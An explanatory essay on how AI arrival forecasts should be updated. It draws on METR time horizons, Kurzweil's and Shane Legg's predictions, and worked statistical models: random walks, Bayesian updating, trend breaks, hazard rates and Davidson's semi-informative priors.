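Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculated that AI could complete tasks with 80% reliability if they were about nine minutes long at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

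METR had already accepted part of this criticism. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human completion times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project, and that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Witkin had pressed the point before Naam, arguing in *Against the METR graph* in January 2026 that the tasks were too unrealistic to show much about whether AI would replace workers. For example, METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no cooperation or competition with other people or AI agents.

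A gap of constant size would delay arrival without changing the slope of the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's newer pace and nearly three years at the old one. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's figures fell further behind the charts from June to October. If this continues, the charts overstate the pace of progress as well as its current level.

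OpenAI's own summary of the data gives a different impression. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13% to 35%. So they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At these lower success rates, the length of task AI could handle had more than doubled.

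Both findings can be true if AI has improved faster at sometimes completing long tasks than at reliably completing short ones. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but real work may be different. Success at OpenAI varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Naam makes a strong case against reading a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. His case about the slope rests on four months of data from one company, at one level of reliability, which is enough to justify a wider forecast range but not certainty about a different trend.

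### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level in 2029. AI researchers were sceptical at first, as TWiT's *Beyond AGI* recounts, but he has kept the date throughout. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him repeating it in a 2026 podcast.

Kurzweil explained his reasoning on the radio programme Science Friday. He said the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys had grown 75-quadrillion-fold in 81 years, as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. He thought that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that the line would reach this level in 2029.

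The growth he described is 56 doublings, or one about every 17 months. The latest machine on his graph performed 135 billion calculations per second, so a trillion was nearly three doublings, or a little over four years, away. Each new computer on the line is evidence for his growth rate, but not for his assumption that a trillion calculations per second is enough for human-level AI. If human-level AI needs a thousand times as much computing power, that adds ten doublings, or about 14 years, and the graph would look the same until 2029 either way.

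Kurzweil allows for some uncertainty. He said in the podcast that people wouldn't be convinced in 2026 but might be in 2027 or 2028, so he seems to treat 2029 as a date by which AI will have arrived. He may well be right, but a doubling time only 10% longer would have moved a 30-year forecast by three years, so by giving a single date he claimed more precision than anybody could have had in 1999.

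### From a line to a distribution

Simple extrapolation is still a good place to start. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. His rule held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Anyone who expected it to end whenever the next advance was hard to foresee would have been wrong for decades. Extrapolations are also easy to check. It took only 20 months to see that METR's seven-month doubling trend was too slow.

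METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also saw no sign of growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so the data can support a growth rate without showing how long it will last. METR notes that small differences in the data at that stage can imply very different ceilings.

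A forecaster can turn a trend line into a distribution of dates by assigning probabilities to several values of each input and calculating the date for every combination. The table shows this for the August 2026 model, using invented probabilities. The middle column uses the original 4.25 doublings, and the others assume the remaining growth is half or twice as large.

| Doubling time | 3.25 doublings left (25%) | 4.25 doublings left (50%) | 5.25 doublings left (25%) |
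|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (25%) | August 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| 5 months (50%) | December 2027 | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| 7 months (25%) | July 2028 | February 2029 | September 2029 |

If the two inputs are independent, the chance of each date is the row's probability times the column's. May 2028 has a 25% chance and is still the median. The 80% interval runs from November 2027 to February 2029.

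This range is too narrow, because every date in it assumes that growth stays exponential. Whether growth is more likely to slow or speed up depends partly on what has been driving it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Spending can't keep growing at such rates indefinitely, so this explanation suggests an eventual slowdown. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, which could increase as AI improves.

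Forecasters often allow for unknown problems only by adding time. Lifland's earlier model had a median of December 2028 for a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. He chose 2030 instead because the model might have missed something, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Progress then turned out to be faster than he had expected, and three months later he and his colleagues expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

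Suppose the forecaster therefore gives a 15% chance to an acceleration that brings the Automated Coder before August 2027 and another 15% to a slowdown that delays it until after 2035, then divides the remaining 70% among the table's dates. The 80% interval widens from 15 months to more than eight years, but the median is still May 2028.

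## Progress at the expected speed when the speed is uncertain

Forecasters who accept that a trend is uncertain have to decide what they are unsure about, because that determines how a year of exactly the expected progress should change the forecast. Depending on what they decide, such a year can leave the median date unchanged or bring it forward by more than four years.

Three more invented forecasters, Dora, Emil and Farah, make their forecasts on 1 January 2027. Dora and Emil follow an index of AI capability that has to rise 60 points before AI arrives. Both expect it to rise 15 points a year, which puts arrival about four years away. The 60 points are made up, but the speed is realistic. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

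### Luck around a known speed

Dora is sure that the average gain is 15 points a year, but she expects each year's gain to vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The extra points from a good year are kept, so the next year starts from a higher level, but its gain doesn't depend on the previous year's luck. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift.

AI arrives when the index first reaches the threshold. Statisticians treat many other waits in the same way. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) describes a family of models in which an event happens once some underlying process reaches a boundary. Tamborrino, Ditlevsen and Lansky (2013), in *Parameter inference from hitting times for perturbed Brownian motion*, give the examples of a machine part that wears until it breaks and a political conflict that ends when social tension reaches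 some level. For a random walk with drift, the waiting time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. If d is the distance to the threshold, μ the average speed and σ the yearly noise, then:

mean wait = d / μ

variance of the wait = d × σ² / μ³

Dora's mean wait is 60 / 15, or four years, so her mean date is January 2031. The variance is 60 × 100 / 3,375, or 1.78, which makes the standard deviation 1.33 years.

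Suppose the index gains exactly 15 points in 2027. The remaining distance is 45 points and the mean wait is three years, so the mean date is still January 2031. The variance falls to 1.33 and the standard deviation to 1.15 years. Dora's median, October 2030, moves by less than a week. Her 80% interval narrows from between July 2029 and October 2032 to between September 2029 and July 2032.

The forecast is narrower because luck has one less year to affect the outcome. After an on-trend year, Dora can therefore keep the same central date but not the same distribution. If she publishes her old interval again in January 2028, she is treating the remaining three years as more uncertain than she did a year earlier, and she should be able to explain why.

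A gain of 25 points would have moved her mean date eight months earlier, and a gain of 5 points would have moved it eight months later. Much bigger revisions are hard to produce in this model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about 18 months earlier in one quarter, from late 2029 to mid-2028. For Dora to move her date that far, the index would have to beat her expectation by about 22 points in three months. Luck typically accounts for only 5 points in a quarter, so a forecaster who makes such a revision must have been unsure about more than luck.

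Progress might instead return to a fixed line after a good or bad year, so one unusual year would have little bearing on the arrival date. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this on the falling costs of 53 technologies, using the data up to a past date to forecast the years that followed. On average, a random walk gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed line, especially over short periods. The noise in a single year was typically about as large as the average yearly improvement, although for transistors it was only about half as large. Dora's noise is two-thirds of her speed, so her index is steadier than most of these technologies.

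Recent AI progress has been smoother still. The 13 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026 all scored within about two points of Epoch AI's trend line, and the changes from one record to the next imply yearly noise of only about four points. If Dora used that figure, the standard deviation of her forecast would be about six months. That is far too narrow for a forecast of when AI will arrive, so most of the uncertainty in a sensible timeline must come from something other than noise around a known trend.

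One source of uncertainty is the threshold. If Dora thinks AI needs 60 points plus or minus 15, the standard deviation of her forecast starts at 1.67 years and falls to 1.53 after an on-trend year. The year brings AI closer to the threshold but doesn't show where the threshold is.

### When doubt about the noise cancels the narrowing

Dora may also be unsure how large the noise is. Her variance then depends on her average estimate of σ². When the remaining distance falls from 60 points to 45, her variance stays the same only if that estimate rises by a third, from 100 to 133.

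An on-trend total can't do this by itself. A gain very close to the expected figure is more likely if the noise is small, so it should make Dora think progress is steadier than she had assumed, which would narrow her forecast further.

Dora's estimate of the noise can rise if the index gained the expected amount over the year but moved erratically along the way. Suppose the index didn't move in three of the four quarters and gained all 15 points in the other one. The quarterly changes then imply a σ² of about 169. If Dora gives that figure the same weight as her earlier estimate of 100, the average is 134. Her standard deviation is then 1.34 years, almost exactly what it was in January 2027.

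So even in Dora's model, the date and the spread can both stay the same. But she would need evidence that progress had become more erratic, and the smooth record of the Epoch Capabilities Index provides little.

### An unknown speed

Emil shares Dora's view of luck but isn't sure of the average speed. His estimate is 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 5, which is how precise he would be after four years of data, since 10 / √4 = 5. He updates it by the rule that Carla, in an earlier example, used for the arrival date. With s for his uncertainty about the speed, it gives:

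weight on the new year = s² / (s² + σ²)

new speed = old speed + weight × (observed gain − old speed)

With s = 5 and σ = 10, the weight is 25 / 125, or 20%. If the index gains 15 points, the gain matches the old speed, so the estimate stays at 15. The uncertainty still falls to 4.5 points, because Emil now has the equivalent of five years of data instead of four.

An observed gain of 29 points would raise the estimate to 15 + 0.2 × 14, or 17.8. Such a gain would be nearly double the expected pace, similar to the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic. A gain of one point, equally far below the expected pace, would lower the estimate to 12.2.

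| Gain in 2027 | Estimated speed | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 15 ± 5 | October 2030 | April 2029 to August 2034 |
| 1 point | 12.2 ± 4.5 | July 2032 | July 2030 to December 2037 |
| 15 points | 15 ± 4.5 | October 2030 | August 2029 to July 2033 |
| 29 points | 17.8 ± 4.5 | August 2029 | November 2028 to February 2031 |

After a year of on-trend progress, Emil's median stays the same to within a week, as Dora's did, but his interval narrows from 5.4 years to 3.9. Most of the narrowing is at the late end, because very slow progress has become less likely.

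The on-trend year also makes Emil's mean date about six weeks earlier by making late dates less likely, if he rules out speeds below 5 points a year. Without a cutoff like this, he has no finite mean, because his bell curve gives a tiny chance to speeds of zero or less, at which AI might never arrive.

A disappointing year makes Emil more certain of the speed but less certain of the date. His interval grows to 7.4 years, because the same range of speeds covers a much wider range of dates when progress is slow and there is a long way to go. The AI Futures Project described the same pattern when a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. The group replied that its uncertainty should fall on average. The uncertainty would probably fall at least slightly if timelines got shorter or stayed about the same, but it could rise if they got longer,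 partly because the group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years.

### How much noise to assume

Emil's response to a gain of 29 points depends heavily on how much of it he attributes to luck. The next table keeps his starting estimate of 15 ± 5 and changes only the noise.

| Noise in one year's gain | Weight on the new year | Speed after a gain of 29 | Remaining uncertainty |
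|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 61% | 23.5 | ± 3.1 |
| 10 points | 20% | 17.8 | ± 4.5 |
| 20 points | 6% | 15.8 | ± 4.9 |

Two forecasters can therefore start with the same estimate, see the same result, and disagree by almost eight points a year about how fast progress will be from then on. One who has watched the Epoch Capabilities Index stay within two points of a line for nearly two years has good reason to use a figure near the top of the table. But a forecaster who thinks the tests miss much of what matters, or that companies have trained their models to do well on them, has reason to use one further down.

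The speed affects the date less than you might expect from these numbers. A gain of 29 points leaves only 31 to go, which would bring Dora's mean date forward by 11 months even if her view of the speed didn't change. Emil's median moves by 14 months. When AI gets ahead of schedule, the progress already made can affect the date more than any resulting change in the progress expected in later years.

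Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could notice a change of speed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They applied their statistical method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, to simulated test scores in which progress suddenly sped up. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half that level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

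The method also raised false alarms 38% of the time, on average, when the simulated progress had not sped up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. The forecaster's estimate has doubled, but they should still think it more likely than not that progress has not sped up. The researchers recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

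Uncertainty about the speed also matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Farmer and Lafond divide the error of a trend forecast into the luck that builds up along the way and the error from having misjudged the speed. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of data, and leaving out a correction for short records, the variance of the error is:

σ² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term is the variance from luck, and the second is the variance from misjudging the speed. They are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Emil's four-year forecast rests on the equivalent of four years of data, so each term contributes half of his variance. Developers had been releasing reasoning models for less than two years when Epoch AI last fitted its trend, so in a forecast of more than about two years from that record alone, most of the variance comes from possible error in the speed.

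Epoch AI tested whether the speed is still changing. It compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models from earlier ones, and separate straight lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of its four measures. But on each measure several curves with accelerating growth also did well, and these would give quite different dates if extended for four years. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

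Emil also needs to remember what he originally expected. If the index gains 15, 18, 22 and 27 points in successive years and he fits a new trend every January, each result may look roughly on trend even though the pace has almost doubled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this problem with the rules AI companies use to detect dangerous acceleration, and recommends measuring the normal rate of progress over a fixed period. This would help forecasters too, because an on-trend result can justify leaving a forecast unchanged only if the trend is the one the forecast assumed.

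### A trend that may break

Farah's main doubt is whether the trend will last. She thinks AI will arrive in 2030 if progress stays on trend in 2027, 2028 and 2029. She gives each year a 70% chance of staying on trend, provided the years before it did. If the trend breaks in any of them, she thinks AI is equally likely to arrive on any date from the start of 2031 to the end of 2050.

The chance of arrival in 2030 starts at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If 2027 is on trend, only two more years have to go well and the chance rises to 49%. After another on-trend year it is 70%. This is the arithmetic of the forum's biased coin applied to dates, and its effect is large:

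| Farah's forecast | Chance of arrival in 2030 | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 34% | October 2035 | May 2037 |
| After one on-trend year | 49% | May 2031 | November 2035 |
| After two on-trend years | 70% | September 2030 | August 2033 |

The first on-trend year had a 70% chance of happening, so it was unsurprising, yet it moves Farah's median more than four years earlier. This is the strongest case for the claim that expected progress should shorten timelines. If she had reported the same median in January 2028 as in January 2027, she would have made a mistake, unless something else that year had made her more pessimistic.

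The change follows from Bayes' rule. If AI is going to arrive in 2030, 2027 has to be on trend. If the trend is going to break at some point, the chance that it lasts through 2027 is only 54%. An on-trend 2027 is therefore nearly twice as likely if AI arrives early as if it arrives late, whereas Ana, in the earlier example, thought it equally likely whatever the arrival date.

Farah knows the 70% exactly, which no real forecaster does. Suppose instead that she thinks the trend is either sturdy, with a 90% chance of continuing each year, or fragile, with a 50% chance, and considers the two equally plausible. The first year still has a 70% chance of being on trend, but the chance of arrival in 2030 starts at 43% and rises to 61% after one on-trend year and 81% after two. The first rise is 18 percentage points, compared with 15 when she knew the 70% exactly, because each good year also makes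 it more likely that the trend is sturdy. This kind of uncertainty can therefore make an on-trend year more informative, even though the forum critic was right that nobody knows the probability that scaling will continue.

The effect is large only if Farah seriously doubts the trend. If she gave each year a 95% chance of staying on trend, one on-trend year would raise the chance of arrival in 2030 only from 86% to 90% and move her median by less than two weeks.

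The evidence on how often trends break is mixed. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks among their technologies, but these were not large or common enough to make trends useless for forecasting. The Epoch Capabilities Index has had one obvious break since the start of 2023, and it was upward. One break in that time is about what a 30% yearly chance would produce, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often breaks happen. Ho and colleagues note that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to spread. They suggest that slower growth in computing power could slow future progress, and that AI's contribution to research could speed it up.

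### Adding the chance of a leap

Farah should also consider results that are much better than expected. Suppose she divides the 30% chance of an off-trend year between a break, with the same consequences as before, and a leap, after which AI arrives during the following year. An on-trend 2027 then rules out a break in that year, which makes her forecast earlier, but also a leap, which makes it later.

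By conservation of expected evidence, the two effects cancel and an on-trend year leaves her mean date unchanged if:

chance of a leap × years it would bring the mean forward = chance of a break × years it would push the mean back

A leap in 2027 would bring Farah's mean date forward by 3.1 years, and a break would push it back by 9.4. These effects roughly balance if a leap is three times as likely as a break, as when their chances are 22.5% and 7.5%. If leaps are any less likely relative to breaks, ordinary progress moves her mean date earlier.

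The condition for the median is different. A leap in 2027 would raise the chance of arrival by her median date from 50% to 100%, and a break would lower it to zero. These changes are equally large, so they cancel if a leap and a break are equally likely. With a 15% chance of each, an on-trend year leaves her median at August 2030 but still moves her mean six months earlier.

A forecaster who thought leaps were more likely than this would be right to lengthen their timeline after a year of ordinary progress. Redwood Research's 2025 revision followed the same logic, since its author had given much faster progress a substantial chance and didn't see it.

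So whether progress at the expected speed should shorten a timeline depends on which surprises the forecaster allowed for. Someone who mainly worried that the trend would fail should move the date earlier, and someone who was counting on a breakthrough should move it later. If the forecaster balanced these possibilities as described above, the date can stay the same, but very early and very late arrival have usually both become less likely.

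On-trend evidence usually narrows a forecast for this reason, but there are exceptions besides Dora's erratic year. Suppose the trend had to hold for five years instead of three, all of Farah's original dates were two years later, and there was no chance of a leap. The chance of early arrival would start at 17%, and an on-trend year would raise it to 24%. The standard deviation of her forecast would rise slightly, from 6.6 years to 6.7, because early arrival, which she had thought unlikely, would have become more probable.

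The table shows what an on-trend 2027 does to each forecast.

| Model | Median date | Mean date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known speed with random noise (Dora) | Stays at October 2030 | Stays at January 2031 | Standard deviation falls from 1.33 to 1.15 years |
| Unknown speed (Emil) | Stays at October 2030 | About six weeks earlier, if he rules out very slow progress | 80% interval shrinks from 5.4 to 3.9 years |
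| 30% yearly chance of a break (Farah) | October 2035 to May 2031 | May 2037 to November 2035 | Standard deviation falls from 6.8 to 6.7 years |
| 15% chance of a break, 15% of a leap | Stays at August 2030 | July 2033 to January 2033 | Standard deviation falls from 6.2 to 5.5 years |
| 7.5% chance of a break, 22.5% of a leap | April 2030 to June 2030 | Stays at August 2031 | Standard deviation falls from 4.8 to 4.2 years |

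## Keeping the same date as years pass without arrival

A forecaster who looks back on a year of AI progress also knows that AI did not arrive that year. Dora, Emil and Farah could ignore this because they had thought there was practically no chance of AI arriving in 2027. Someone who thinks AI could come soon has to take it into account, since each year that passes rules out a year in which they thought it might arrive.

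If AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the likelihood of that observation is zero for an arrival date in 2027 and 100% for any later date. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster therefore removes 2027 and divides every other probability by the chance the forecast had given to AI not arriving by the end of that year.

The invented forecast gave 10% to 2027, 25% to 2028 and 20% to 2029. If 2027 passes without arrival, the forecaster divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 55% to 50%, so the median only just stays at 2029. If 2028 also passes without arrival, the median moves to 2030 and the mean has gone from 2031 to 2033, and both changes happen without any other news about AI.

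If AI has not arrived and the old forecast gave it a probability p of arriving by today, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + p) / 2. A forecaster who thought AI had no chance of arriving by now keeps the old median, while one who gave it a 50% chance has to move to the old 75th percentile, which can be many years later.

### A constant chance each year

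In the simplest model of waiting, AI has the same chance of arriving in every short period, provided it hasn't arrived already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. With a constant rate of h per year:

chance of no arrival within t years = e^(−h × t)

median wait = ln(2) / h

If the rate of AI's arrival is a constant 10% a year, the median wait is 6.9 years. If a year passes and AI hasn't arrived, the median wait is still 6.9 years, so the median date moves back by a year. Physicists use the same formula for a radioactive atom, which is no closer to decaying after a thousand years than it was at the start.

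A forecaster who answers "about seven years" every January for a decade can therefore be consistent. The model suits a problem whose solution depends on an idea somebody might have at any time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes such problems, which need "insight", from those that need "grind", a large but predictable amount of work. It argues that managers often estimate the length of large projects quite well, whereas mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture.

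A model with a constant, known rate of arrival is much less suitable if forecasters can see AI getting closer, because it implies that no new AI system, however good, has any bearing on the arrival date.

### When the rate is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened yet, can learn about it by waiting. Suppose the rate is either 10% or 2%, and the two seem equally likely. The chance of ten years passing without arrival is 35% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower one. After those ten years, the probability that the higher rate is correct has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the overall chance of arrival in the next year has fallen from 6% to 4.4%.

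Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risks. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person hears how much effort is going into the field and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what this person should believe in 2021.

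One answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has always risen before. His rule treats every possible rate of success as equally likely at the start. After n failed years and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (n + 2). For AGI, 64 failed years give a 1/66 chance of arrival in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

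Davidson thought this much too high. The same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

He replaced the rule's starting chance of 1/2 with a much lower one, 1/N, and added a number v that controls how quickly failures reduce it:

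chance of success in the next year, after n failures = 1 / (N + n / v)

Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes" because it works as if the forecaster had already seen that many successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a 1/100 chance of success in the first year. After 100 failed years, the annual chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A very large v gives the constant known rate of the previous model.

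Davidson preferred a v of 1. The chance that the first n years all fail is then (N − 1) / (N + n − 1), which reaches one half after N − 1 years, so the median wait starts at N − 1 years. Each failed year adds a year to the median wait. Because that wait is also counted from a year later, the median date moves two years later. With a v of 10, it moves about 13 months later.

His central value for the starting chance was 1/300. He based it partly on 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals, which had taken a median of 75 years to achieve. After 64 failures, the chance falls only to 1/364, because a run of failures that long was 82% likely from the start. But the median date moves from 2255 to 2383.

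Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who gave it less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The years without AGI favour the more pessimistic starting estimates, but only moderately. If first-year chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000 had seemed equally plausible in 1956, 64 years without AGI would have lowered the probability of the 1/100 estimate from 50% to 39%.

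The result depends more on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each attempt is a calendar year, but 15% if each is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. The second figure is higher because computing power was growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. Combining several versions, he got 8%, and thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible.

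These figures all leave out how capable AI is, as Davidson acknowledged. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission probably now makes them too low. The figures are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI, but every forecaster now knows something about it.

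### When the required level is unknown

A year without arrival can also make arrival more likely in the next year. Suppose AI capability grows by the same known amount every year, and the level needed is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next ten years of growth. At the outset, each year then has a 10% chance of arrival, and the median is year 5.

If the first year passes without arrival, nine equally likely years are left and the median moves from year 5 to year 5.5. The median date is now six months later, but the median wait is six months shorter. The chance of arrival in the coming year rises from 10% to 11% because AI has passed some of the levels that might have been enough, leaving fewer. After five years without arrival, the chance of arrival in the next year is 20% and the median is year 7.5.

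This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The mean date starts at year 5. There is a 10% chance that AI arrives during the first year, on average halfway through it, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and the mean moves to year 5.5. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.

Few forecasters could be sure that ten years of growth will be enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it won't be, and the other 80% is spread evenly over the ten years. The median starts at 6.25 years and slips by six months after the first year without arrival, much as before. But after nine such years, the chance that the required level lies beyond the tenth year has risen from 20% to 71%, and the median has moved beyond year 10. The chance of arrival in the next year has also risen, from 8% to 29%.

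The table shows what one year without arrival does in each model if the forecaster learns nothing else.

| What the forecaster believes | Chance of arrival in the next year | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| The required level falls somewhere within ten years of steady growth | Rises from 10% to 11% | Six months later |
| The hazard rate is constant and known | Stays the same | One year later |
| The hazard rate is unknown (Davidson's model with a v of 1) | Falls slightly | Two years later |

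After a year passes without arrival, a forecaster who gave that year any real chance can keep the same median date only if other evidence pointed to an earlier arrival strongly enough to offset this.

### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away. A constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year would justify that forecast indefinitely. But a forecaster who had a 20-year median in 1956, and was as unsure of the rate as Davidson's model is, should by 2012 have expected to wait another 76 years. To keep saying "twenty years", they would have needed either great confidence in the rate or enough good news from AI research to offset 56 years of waiting.

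Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke on 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single date for human-level AI. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which included 34 of the dates, or 36%. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory that people expect AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

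Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, but this comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the spreadsheet column used to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and that some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In Armstrong's new analysis, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers predicted arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

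Armstrong and Sotala called the preference for 16 to 25 years weak evidence for the joke, which seems right, since nearly two-thirds of the predictions were outside that range. The database also consists mostly of predictions by different people at different times, so it can't show that anyone kept postponing a date. A field can seem permanently twenty years from AI even if every member sticks to one date, as long as newcomers with later dates keep joining.

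### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, kept the same forecast date as the remaining time shrank. At the end of 2009 he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out a full distribution, 2025 was his mode, but his mean was 2028 because he gave a fair chance to the 2030s. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic. Anyone who compared his old "2025" with his new "2028" would have mistaken a more precise description of his beliefs for a three-year delay.

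Legg's 90% range was 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

In December 2011, Legg announced that he was once again leaving the forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. It assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene. Two numbers, μ and σ, define such a curve:

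mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mode was 13 years from the start of 2012, and the mean was 16. These figures imply that μ is about 2.70 and σ about 0.37. The median wait was therefore 14.9 years, which put the median date near the end of 2026.

Legg's decision to leave his forecast unchanged in 2011 was reasonable, since he had given AGI practically no chance of arriving in the two years after his 2009 post. Years without AGI began to matter much later, because on the 2011 curve the chance of arrival was 5% before 2020 but 50% by late November 2026. The table shows what the 2011 curve implies at later dates if the only new information is that AGI hasn't arrived.

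| Time | Median of the 2011 curve | Chance before 2028 | Chance by the end of 2028 | Legg's stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | December 2026 | 57% | 64% | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | December 2028 | 42% | 51% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | June 2030 | 26% | 36% | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | January 2031 | 17% | 30% | 50% by 2028 |
| Late November 2026 | Early 2031 | 15% | 28% | About 65% before 2028 |

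Legg gave the October 2023 forecast in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he probably meant the end of 2028. If so, his forecast was almost exactly what his old curve would have given after 12 years if he had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported in December 2025 that Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it could be about two years away. If he meant the start of 2028, his old curve gave only 26%. To move from 26% to 50%, he would have needed evidence about three times as likely to appear if AGI were coming before 2028 as if it were coming later.

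He was still "comfortable" with 50% in mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). Even setting aside the 2011 curve, keeping that figure for nine months required some evidence for earlier arrival. If in December he had spread his 50% evenly over the two years to the start of 2028, non-arrival alone would have lowered it to 39% by September.

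Ten weeks later, on 25 November, Legg answered "Actually, yes" when asked whether he had changed his forecast. His provisional estimate was now about 65% for arrival before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Moving from the old curve's 15% to 65% required evidence about ten times as likely if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as if it arrives later.

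Fifteen years of AI research plausibly supplied such evidence. Legg said on the podcast that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would reward anyone who found algorithms that could use them. He thought that during the 2020s developers would then be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011 nobody could be sure that anyone would find such algorithms in time, but in 2023 Legg thought developers had reached that point.

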